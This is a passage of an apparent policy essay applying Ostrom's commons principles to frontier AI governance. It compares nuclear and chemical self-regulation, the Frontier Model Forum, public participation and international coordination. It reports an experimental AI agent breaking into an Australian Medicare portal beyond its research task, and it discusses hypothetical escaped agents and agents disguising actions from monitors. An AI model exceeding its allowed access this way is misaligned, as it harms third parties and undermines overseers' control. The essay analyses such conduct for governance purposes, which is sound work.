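The nuclear and chemical programmes had similar layers of governance and gave members a similar say, so those principles can't explain much of the difference in results. The most likely explanations are who belonged, who inspected them and what happened to the worst performers. In Cox and colleagues' review, the principles on membership and monitoring have some of the stronger support, but graduated sanctions do not.

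Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and the industries differed in other ways too. Nuclear power had far fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. A serious reactor accident would also be impossible to hide, whereas a chemical company's pollution hurt the industry's reputation only if people noticed. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can respond to reputational harm by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct, while a fishing cooperative can't restore fish stocks that way.

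King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the outcome. In INPO's case, its own members had the knowledge and the NRC was the outsider.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In mid-2025, its *Membership* page also listed Amazon and Meta, but not xAI or the Chinese developers.

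To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models. It must acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with them, and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations, take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. These conditions require more than signing a pledge. But a company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model, because they require only that its reviews be able to stop a release.

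According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of member companies sit on the operating board, and members' fees fund the organisation. The Forum develops best practices, supports research and helps share information. None of these tasks involves inspecting, grading or penalising members.

The Forum most resembles INPO in its information sharing. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) describes an agreement, signed by all members, that covers weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to include other frontier companies.

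The sharing is voluntary and confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what a company has kept back. Members may also share some things more readily than others. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in April 2026 to use the Forum to exchange information on Chinese attempts to copy their models. Each company wants help against a common opponent, but it has much less incentive to tell a rival that its own agents have escaped. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools and warns against confusing them. INPO passes information along, and its inspectors also check whether anyone has used it.

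Judged by Ostrom's principles, the Forum has a boundary that excludes some important developers, and its members have a say in the rules. It lacks the monitoring and sanctions that distinguished INPO from Responsible Care. It is therefore closer to early Responsible Care, although no comparable study has tested the Forum's effect on safety.

### A planned standards authority

Three of the Forum's founders want something stronger. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

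Li Jia's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest public account of the plan. The authority would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier promises. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though stronger models from those developers could come under the standards later.

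This would fill several of the Forum's gaps, but the new authority would be weaker than FINRA. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion forces them to stop. FINRA can also fine them, and a federal agency oversees its work. The AI companies hoped to launch their authority by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer expelled from it could carry on as before.

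### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

When INPO began, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory and state regulators set their prices, so an engineer could inspect another company's reactor without helping a competitor win customers. AI developers compete directly, and some believe that a lead could become decisive. Musk has proposed that developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would be the closest equivalent to INPO's inspections, but it would expose trade secrets.

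Self-regulation can survive ordinary competition. Many nuclear plants began selling power in competitive markets in the late 1990s, and the economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that their safety got worse. But these plants could compete by running more reliably, which INPO helped them do, whereas an AI developer may have to finish later to be safer.

An agreement to slow AI development would also raise antitrust problems. INPO largely avoided these because its standards covered how utilities ran their reactors, not how much electricity they sold. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a federal law that protects some joint research would only partly protect such an agreement. Common standards for containing AI agents or securing model weights would be closer to INPO's work and easier to defend under antitrust law.

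INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like. Nearly all American reactors used one of two basic designs and ran for decades, so a lesson about a valve stayed useful for years. INPO is only now taking on less familiar technology. ANS's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that a company whose reactor is cooled by liquid sodium has joined. AI models change within months, and nobody can tell whether one is safe by looking at it. The practices around the models change more slowly, so peer inspectors could still check whether alarms reach the right people, whether logs are complete and whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet.

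Finally, the utilities had already seen a reactor melt at Three Mile Island. AI developers have had the attack on Hugging Face, which Holland & Knight describe as a wake-up call for the industry. Like Three Mile Island, the attack frightened the industry but did limited harm to the public. But the owner of Three Mile Island lost a reactor and faced a clean-up costing about $1 billion, whereas OpenAI mainly lost time. Even a worse disaster does not guarantee better rules. After Bhopal killed thousands of people, the chemical industry took almost five years to produce a weaker programme than the one the utilities had set up in nine months.

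A law could give AI developers some of the utilities' motive by making them share the cost of one another's accidents, as Price-Anderson does. Suppose five developers each had to pay a fifth of the damage from any accident, and an accident caused $10 billion in damage. If the careless developer in the earlier example cut its yearly risk from 10% to 9%, each of the other four would save an average of $20 million a year, enough to pay for many inspectors. The scheme could work for accidents the companies could afford, but it would add little deterrent against a catastrophe that bankrupted them all.

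## People who bear the risk but have no part in the rules

Ostrom's third principle is that most of the people affected by the rules of a commons can help change them. Her second includes the idea that members should receive benefits in proportion to what they contribute. Both work partly because those who make the rules also live with the results. If farmers vote to put off repairing their canal, their own fields go dry, and they have a reason to vote differently next year.

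A group of AI developers could also vote to put off a repair, but if that led to a catastrophe, most of the victims would have had no vote. They may have benefited from AI through cheaper services or better medicines, but the developers earn the revenue and decide how much danger to accept.

### The cartel objection

Ostrom's wording refers to "individuals affected by the operational rules". This could mean the people who must obey a rule or the people who suffer if the rule is bad. In a village, these are nearly the same people, so the difference hardly matters. In frontier AI, a few companies would have to obey the rules, but a bad rule could harm anyone. If "affected" covers only the companies, they could satisfy Ostrom's wording and still leave the public in danger.

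A cartel can be a well-run commons for its members. In the early 1990s, five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on prices and sales quotas. They reported their sales every month, and any producer that exceeded its quota was supposed to compensate by buying from the others. The members knew who belonged, made their own rules, monitored one another and had a mild remedy for cheating. The farmers who bought the lysine paid higher prices as a result.

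Suppose five AI developers agree that if one company's agents escape, it will tell the other four within a day but tell nobody else for six months. Every company bound by the rule voted for it. They inspect each other's records, fine anyone who leaks, and settle disputes at a monthly meeting. The rule might even prevent some escapes, because the companies learn from one another. But if an escaped agent entered a hospital's computers, the companies would not tell the hospital for six months.

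Agreements between developers don't necessarily work against the public. The nuclear utilities kept the grades from INPO's inspections secret, and the inspections probably still made people near the reactors safer. But the utilities stood to lose their whole business if any plant had a serious accident.

### Is it enough that developers would suffer too?

Developers can reply that a large enough catastrophe would kill their own staff and their families along with everyone else, whereas the lysine producers lost nothing when farmers overpaid. How much this restrains a developer depends on its share of the harm relative to its share of the gain.

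Suppose a new model would bring the world a total gain of *G*, of which its developer keeps 20%. It would also cause an expected harm of *H*, of which the developer bears 1%. The developer profits from releasing the model if

0.2*G* > 0.01*H*, that is, if *H* < 20*G*.

The world as a whole gains only if *H* < *G*.

| Total gain | Total expected harm | Result for everyone together | Result for the developer |
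|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +50 | 20 − 0.5 = +19.5 |
| 100 | 500 | −400 | 20 − 5 = +15 |
| 100 | 1,900 | −1,800 | 20 − 19 = +1 |
| 100 | 2,500 | −2,400 | 20 − 25 = −5 |

In the last row, where the harm is 25 times the gain, the developer holds back because of its own exposure. In the two rows above that, it goes ahead and everyone together is worse off.

If the developer bore 20% of the harm, the same as its share of the gain, it would release the model only when *H* < *G*, so Ostrom's proportionality would lead to the right decision. Making the developer bear a larger share could also do damage. If it bore all the harm but kept only 20% of the gain, it would lose 30 by releasing the model in the first row, so it would withhold a model that would leave everyone together 50 better off.

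Proportional shares work less well for precautions, because the developer usually pays the whole cost of a precaution. Suppose a safety test costs the developer 2 and removes 100 of expected harm. If the developer bears 1% of the harm, running the test saves it only 1, so it skips the test. Even with a 20% share, it would skip a test that costs 2 and removes 8, because it would save only 1.6. A rule requiring the test would still be necessary.

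A share of 1% may be too high if it is based on the number of victims, since a company with 5,000 employees has fewer than one in a million of the world's people. People don't think of their own deaths in this way, but fear of dying may still not be enough to stop a dangerous release. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, and an engineer who would accept that risk to her own life for $10,000 would earn $50,000 from it. Considering only herself, she would favour the release, even though the expected number of deaths is eight million. Fear for her own life gives her a reason to count only her own death. Concern for everyone else may well restrain her, but a company can't prove to outsiders that its staff have that concern.

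A developer's fear of catastrophe has little effect if she expects a rival to build the same model anyway, since she would face the danger whatever she did. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also suggests that an industry's own rules do less to protect outsiders. It seems to have reduced accidents, which injured the companies' own workers, but not pollution.

Another approach is to share the gain. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a levy of 2.5% on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators to pay for public computing power. This may be fair to the people whose land and electricity the industry uses, but it would hardly change a developer's decisions about risk. If the levy took 2.5% of the developer's gain in the example, it would fall from 20 to 19.5, and the developer would still release models whose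 expected harm was 19 times their total benefit.

### Who the affected parties are

Stern's rewording, which gives a say to all "interested and affected parties", avoids the ambiguity in Ostrom's wording. But he recognised that somebody still has to decide which groups take part in making which rules, and that the subject may be hard even for experts. He thought research on public participation had found workable methods, but he did not say how to choose the participants when the whole world is at risk.

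Workers at the AI companies are the easiest group to identify, and they know the most. They may own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Former employees told a British parliamentary committee that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

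People in other countries have a claim to a say in the rules because catastrophic harm would not stop at the borders of the United States or China. *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’* (Jones, 2023) describes the same mismatch in climate change, where poorer countries have emitted less but are generally more exposed to the damage. The United States produced about 25% of carbon dioxide emissions from 1751 to 2017, and Africa about 3%. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people accounted for 52% of emissions and the poorest half for 7%.

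Precautions can harm outsiders too. Jones points out that some countries encouraged ethanol fuel to cut emissions, which diverted food crops and raised prices for poor people. Similarly, a rule that kept advanced models out of most countries might reduce the risk of a biological attack, but it might also deprive a clinic with no specialist of useful medical advice. The people who depend on that clinic have a stake in both how strict the rule is and whether an attack happens.

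Future people have the most to lose from human extinction, but they can't vote, sue or answer a survey. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10<sup>10</sup> expected lives, more than the number of people alive today.

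Anyone who claims to speak for these people can bring in their own opinions. Cremer and Kemp criticise an influential definition of existential catastrophe that includes a permanent failure to reach an extremely advanced level of technology. On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be a catastrophe. For the sake of future generations, someone who accepts it might oppose a lasting halt to AI development, while someone else might demand one. Cremer and Kemp think that a powerful and unrepresentative minority should not settle such questions for humanity, though they concede that an unusual view may be correct.

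Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews public bodies' decisions and makes recommendations but can't overrule them. An office like this can at least make officials explain how they have considered the distant future.

### What power each form of participation gives

| Form | Who takes part | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | Citizens of one country, through representatives | Require tests, set penalties, forbid an activity | Foreigners and future people have no vote |
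| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of the public | Study a question and recommend an answer | The government can ignore it |
| Public input on a model's rules | People the developer invites | Influence how a model behaves | The developer chooses the questions and can ignore the answers |
| Liability | People who have suffered harm and can prove the cause | Obtain compensation | Comes too late for the largest harms |
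| Board seats | Whoever appoints the directors | Vote on the company's decisions | The other directors can outvote them |
| International body | Governments, including those without AI companies | Negotiate common rules | Powerful states can refuse to join |

In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a chair considered the constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017. They recommended letting parliament legislate on abortion, and about 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The assembly had this effect because politicians decided to hold a referendum after receiving its advice. An assembly on AI would need a similar commitment from someone with legal power.

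Public input on a model's rules gives people little say over catastrophic risk. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. This is a practical way to learn whether people want a chatbot to give balanced answers. But nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more dangerous models or how much catastrophic risk they would accept.

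Liability could bring a developer's share of the harm closer to its share of the gain, but at present developers can often avoid it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If a hospital agrees by contract to pay for any harm a model causes, the developer's share could fall well below the 1% in the example. The committee wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent the harm.

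Board seats give people a say in decisions before they are made, rather than compensation afterward. In German companies with more than 2,000 workers, employees elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders normally control the choice of the chair, who can break a tie. A similar law for AI developers would give staff access to information and a vote on the company's plans. But staff with valuable shares might vote like the other shareholders, and the public would still have no seat.

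Politicians can learn from surveys what voters worry about, but surveys give people no power. In a JWS Research survey of Australians in August 2026, 44% saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The results suggest that many Australians would welcome caution, but a regulator can't learn from a general question about AI which dangers people would accept in return for which benefits.

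### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Before the break-in, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes documents tabled in parliament.

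| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach during a review of past training and test runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | Agency staff first see the email |
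| September 15 | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days and knew about it for at least 29 before telling anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government.

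The damage was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. But Australians had no part in deciding whether to test an agent on the open internet, and they had to rely on the company to learn what the agent had done.

The government's interests were not quite the same as the public's either. The agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A company and an agency can both have reasons to delay bad news. Parliament gave officials a reason to act sooner, and a ministerial adviser suggested informing the AI Safety Institute early the next week "as we will get asked when they were advised".

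Two parliamentary inquiries then looked into the matter. The Senate inquiry, led by the Greens, invited Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to a hearing on October 1, but neither attended. OpenAI and Anthropic both said the invitation had come too late (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*). The request was voluntary, though senators could order witnesses to attend (Australian press reports relayed in Sputnik, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called to Australian Senate Over Government System Breach*). Such an order would probably have no force against people in California.

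OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a separate committee in Sydney on October 6. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes the committee as 12 Labor, Liberal and independent politicians. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He also said OpenAI had changed its practice and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

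The committee could question witnesses in public and make recommendations, but it could not fine OpenAI or order it to stop a training run. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

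The committee quickly took its advice to the government. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that it wrote to the Prime Minister on October 12, recommending independent audits and a duty to report incidents. On November 10, the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents rapidly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* also reports that a government review proposed making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The government had already promised national AI standards in July, so the hearing was not the only cause of these plans.

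Little of this is law yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the government has not said which companies the rules will cover or when they will start. Parliament is expected to receive the proposals in 2027.

Australia's influence depends largely on its market. The planned rules would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate there, and OpenAI has reason to want that business. A small, poor country could hold the same hearing, but a company would lose little by staying away. Even Australia's government has a reason not to be too strict, because it wants AI companies to invest there.

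### Is broad participation too slow or too uninformed?

Participation is too slow for some decisions. The Australian committee wrote its letter 53 days after parliament set up the committee, which was fast for a legislature but is more than half the length of a 100-day training run. Nobody should have to consult the public before disconnecting an agent that is attacking a hospital. But the public or its representatives can decide in advance that a developer must stop such a run at once and warn the victim within a day, and engineers can then apply that rule without asking anyone.

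Many technical questions are also unsuitable for a vote. Randomly chosen citizens can't easily judge whether a monitoring tool will catch an agent that disguises its actions, but they can judge how soon a victim should hear about a break-in, which OpenAI's specialists got wrong. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company had been inventing a standard for its own voluntary disclosures and should probably have consulted more people. A hospital manager or a minister could have told OpenAI in August that a month was too long to wait.

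*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's protections, beginning with the lack of a definition of unacceptable harm. It proposes that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules and could pause dangerous training. Ministers would still answer only to British voters, though their decisions could affect people elsewhere.

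The two kinds of question can be hard to separate. An expert who calls a 1 in 10,000 risk "negligible" is making a value judgement as well as an estimate. Stern, who proposed combining scientific analysis with public discussion, also wanted the scientists to be accountable to the people affected. That accountability is especially important in AI, where the companies employ many of the leading experts.

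Including a wide range of participants can also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. The Australian hearings dealt with musicians' copyright as well as rogue agents. The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, and Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) draws only on the first six in its section on frontier AI safety. The others cover matters such as data centres, copyright and surveillance at work. These concerns are legitimate, and many affect people now, but a body that must consider them all may have little time for a disaster that has never happened.

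Giving affected people a part in the rules doesn't guarantee caution. People with an incurable disease are also affected, and they might accept a higher risk of catastrophe than a careful developer would if faster progress gave them a chance of a cure.

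## Nested layers of governance and a risk of global scale

After the Medicare breach, Australia's parliament could question OpenAI but had no power over how the company trained its models in California. Ostrom's last two principles concern this division of authority. The seventh is that the state accepts the users' right to organise, and the eighth is that larger systems have layers of organisation, each handling problems at its own scale.

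The irrigation system around Valencia follows both. Farmers on each canal follow that canal's rules under a syndic they elect. When the river Turia runs low, the farmers on one canal can't decide alone how to share the water, so the canals' syndics agree on when to start dry-period restrictions. A river-basin authority of the Spanish state manages the large reservoirs upstream. Spanish law also lists the farmers' water court among the country's traditional courts, so its rulings are legally binding.

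This division of work depends on most problems staying at the lowest level. If a farmer leaves his gate open too long, the people who lose water are mainly on the same canal, where they can see the gate and complain to the syndic. The higher levels can then concentrate on problems that a single canal can't settle, such as a drought. They also need the power to settle those problems, which the syndics and the basin authority have.

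### When the harm leaves the canal

A model trained in one building can do harm in every country, so the developer and its neighbours can't contain a serious failure by themselves. In *The Institutional Dimensions of Environmental Change* (2002), the political scientist Oran Young calls this a problem of fit. In his view, an institution works well only if its features match those of the problem it governs. A country that manages the fish in its own waters well can still lose them to foreign boats if they swim out to sea.

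Governments have a similar difficulty with AI. Suppose a precaution would cost American developers 100 and remove 1,000 of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A government that counted only the harm to its own residents would value the precaution as follows.

| Who decides | Share of the world's people | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| California | 0.5% | 5 |
| United States | 4% | 40 |
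| United States and China together | 21% | 210 |

Neither California nor the United States would require the precaution on its own, although its benefit to the world is ten times its cost. The two great powers would require it if they decided together. If the expected harm were 10,000, the United States would have reason enough to act alone, since its share would be about 400. The mismatch therefore does the most damage with medium-sized risks. A government that believed in a real danger of human extinction would have reason to act even if it cared only about its own people.

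Institutions can also be too slow for the problem. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and a developer could finish about four 100-day training runs between December 2026 and the start of those audits.

Stern's warning about local autonomy applies to frontier AI. A state or country may offer an AI company lenient rules because it gains jobs and taxes by attracting the company, while people elsewhere share the danger. Stern proposed that higher authorities restrict local freedom in such cases. The US federal government can restrict the states, but no higher authority can restrict the United States and China.

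### Ostrom on acting before a treaty

Climate change also has to be managed without a world government. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Ostrom argued against waiting for a global treaty. Households, companies, cities and countries all produce emissions, and many of them can gain from cutting their own. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. Smaller groups can also try different policies, learn from one another and build the trust that a larger agreement needs.

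Ostrom acknowledged that this approach has problems. Factories may move to places with weaker rules, policies may conflict, certificates may be worthless, and some people will free-ride. She thought a global policy would also be necessary, but that local efforts could begin without it.

Some AI precautions offer the local benefits Ostrom had in mind. A company that guards its model weights protects its own property, and one that keeps its agents contained avoids lawsuits. Companies and states can pursue these precautions without waiting for a treaty. But a company that holds back a dangerous capability loses sales and gets little in return. Another developer's model may also have the same capability within months, whereas most of the emissions avoided by insulating a house stay avoided.

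### The layers in December 2026

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from late November, lists California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut among the states with rules on frontier AI. Connecticut's rules are narrower, covering internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Bills in Congress would require audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by then. The table below adds the other layers of governance.

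| Layer | What it can decide | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether to train, use or release its own model | Bind any other developer |
| Industry body (the Frontier Model Forum) | What its members share about threats and methods | Inspect or penalise members |
| US states | What developers must publish and report; whether to sue them | Control a foreign developer that has no business there |
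| US federal government | Chip exports, its own purchases, voluntary tests by CAISI | Require safety tests of all frontier models, unless Congress passes a law |
| European Union | The duties of developers that offer models in the EU, and whether a model may stay on sale there | Stop a training run in California or Beijing |
| Network of national AI institutes | Shared methods for testing models | Give orders to a developer or a government |
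| US–China channel | How the two governments warn each other | Inspect a laboratory or enforce a limit |

Ten members, including the EU but not China, founded the network of institutes in 2024. China's government can stop a developer on its own territory, but no layer of governance can check whether developers in China and the United States are keeping to the same limit, or order them all to stop. Even within the United States, no agency has a clear legal power to approve or refuse a frontier model on safety grounds.

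The federal layer may change soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Leadership Now, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

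OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a different division of labour. Congress would adopt the approach that the states have tested and then override state laws on the same frontier risks. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend safeguards. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The plan would give the public more information, and OpenAI argues that a single national framework would give companies certainty. The plan would also leave the release decision with the developer and stop states from setting stricter rules on those risks.

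### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" throughout. Neither statement defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asks whether it could mean a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel.

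A channel between the two governments could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

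Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start.

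This is a notable change for a president who had rejected guardrails in September, but it falls well short of an agreement that either side could verify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### A dangerous test result

Suppose a large developer in California finds in December 2026 that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not escaped. If the developer's safety framework calls for pausing work on the model, California law requires the developer to follow it.

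California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A worrying test result does not count as one. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state might therefore not hear about the virus until March.

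| Who might need to know | Must the developer tell them at once? | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | Sue if the developer breaks its own framework |
| New York | No, its law starts in January 2027 | Little before then |
| CAISI | No, unless the developer has agreed to | Test the model and give advice |
| European Commission | Probably not, if the developer keeps the model in-house | Restrict the model if it comes to the EU |
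| Rival developers | No | Test and pause their own models |
| China's government | No | Stop a Chinese developer |

A bill before the Senate would close part of this gap. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that large AI suppliers to the Defense Department would have 72 hours to tell the department about any development that poses an acute national security risk. The department would then have seven days to inform two congressional committees. The virus result would probably qualify. But the bill covers only companies that hold or seek large defence contracts, and it would not itself require anyone to stop the model.

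Now suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and working on a similar model. American officials can slow its work by restricting chips. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips through data centres abroad and put seven Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist. Such measures don't affect chips the Chinese developer already has. Unless Beijing intervened, the American developer's pause would delay the arrival of such a model by at most about six months.

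Beijing would have a strong reason to intervene, since about one person in six lives in China and a virus could reach them. But it would first have to believe the warning. Chinese officials might suspect a trick to slow a competitor, and the Americans could hardly prove their case without showing how the model did it. The Chinese developer would also learn from the warning that the capability was achievable. Experts from both governments might be able to establish the danger through a joint test without revealing the method, but no such arrangement exists.

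### The coordination gap

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that current policies focus mostly on prevention and too little on what happens when it fails. Companies have internal triggers, such as a test score that calls for stronger safeguards, but they lack a shared vocabulary for failures that spread from one field to another, an agreed order in which to alert people, and common knowledge of how others would respond. They might first discuss these questions during a crisis.

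Other dangerous fields have tools for this. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear events, so officials don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, and the participants would practise them.

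Comparing plans could reveal gaps that no single plan shows. For instance, a cloud company might plan to cut off a dangerous model when a government agency asks, while the agency plans to ask once the company has confirmed the danger. Each could then wait for the other while the model keeps running.

The registry would be less useful where the problem is incentives. Mengesha attributes the collapse of cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments to uncertainty about what others would do. But in their experiment with pledges, when the threshold was uncertain, most players would have gained by keeping their chips even if they had known everyone else's plans. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act as promised, which would change the incentive. Companies that doubted their own plans would then have a reason to promise very little, and he recognises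 that some might file plans they did not intend to carry out.

Like Ostrom, Mengesha would start with a few willing countries or companies and connect their procedures later. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives a reason to worry about this approach. When a technology is new, countries know little about its effects and a few of them control most of it, so they agree only on weak rules. By the time they could agree on stronger ones, industries and institutions have formed around the weak ones, and governments tend to make the existing rules more binding without changing their content much. Rabitz illustrates this with nuclear power and synthetic biology.

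If Rabitz is right, early AI rules that only require companies to publish documents could become the pattern for later treaties. He expects late rules to be constrained as well, so waiting is no better. It is therefore worthwhile for the first rules to include a date for revision and some power to stop a dangerous model.

### Official recognition

A state can recognize a group by merely leaving it alone or by lending it some state authority. The Frontier Model Forum is left alone, while the water court in Valencia has state authority, and INPO had some through its dealings with the nuclear regulator. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would apparently operate without such authority. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that Sam Altman told staff they would have to create such a body without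 relying on the US government to lead.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers by their spending, has argued for the stronger kind. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, but would lose that protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly. Government would audit the private bodies and could revoke their licences.

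The case for this is that specialists can revise a standard faster than a legislature can, and that several bodies could try different methods. Government would not need to employ experts in every technique, but could still remove a body that did its job badly. The arrangement resembles that of a canal community that writes its own rules under a law that makes them binding.

But private bodies that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, as auditors do. Protection from lawsuits also reduces the share of the harm that the developer bears, so the standards would have to improve safety by more than the protection weakened it. The protection appeals least to a company with few assets, because victims could collect little from it anyway. Such a company might stay outside the scheme, although it could be the most dangerous developer.

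### Does competition law forbid restraint?

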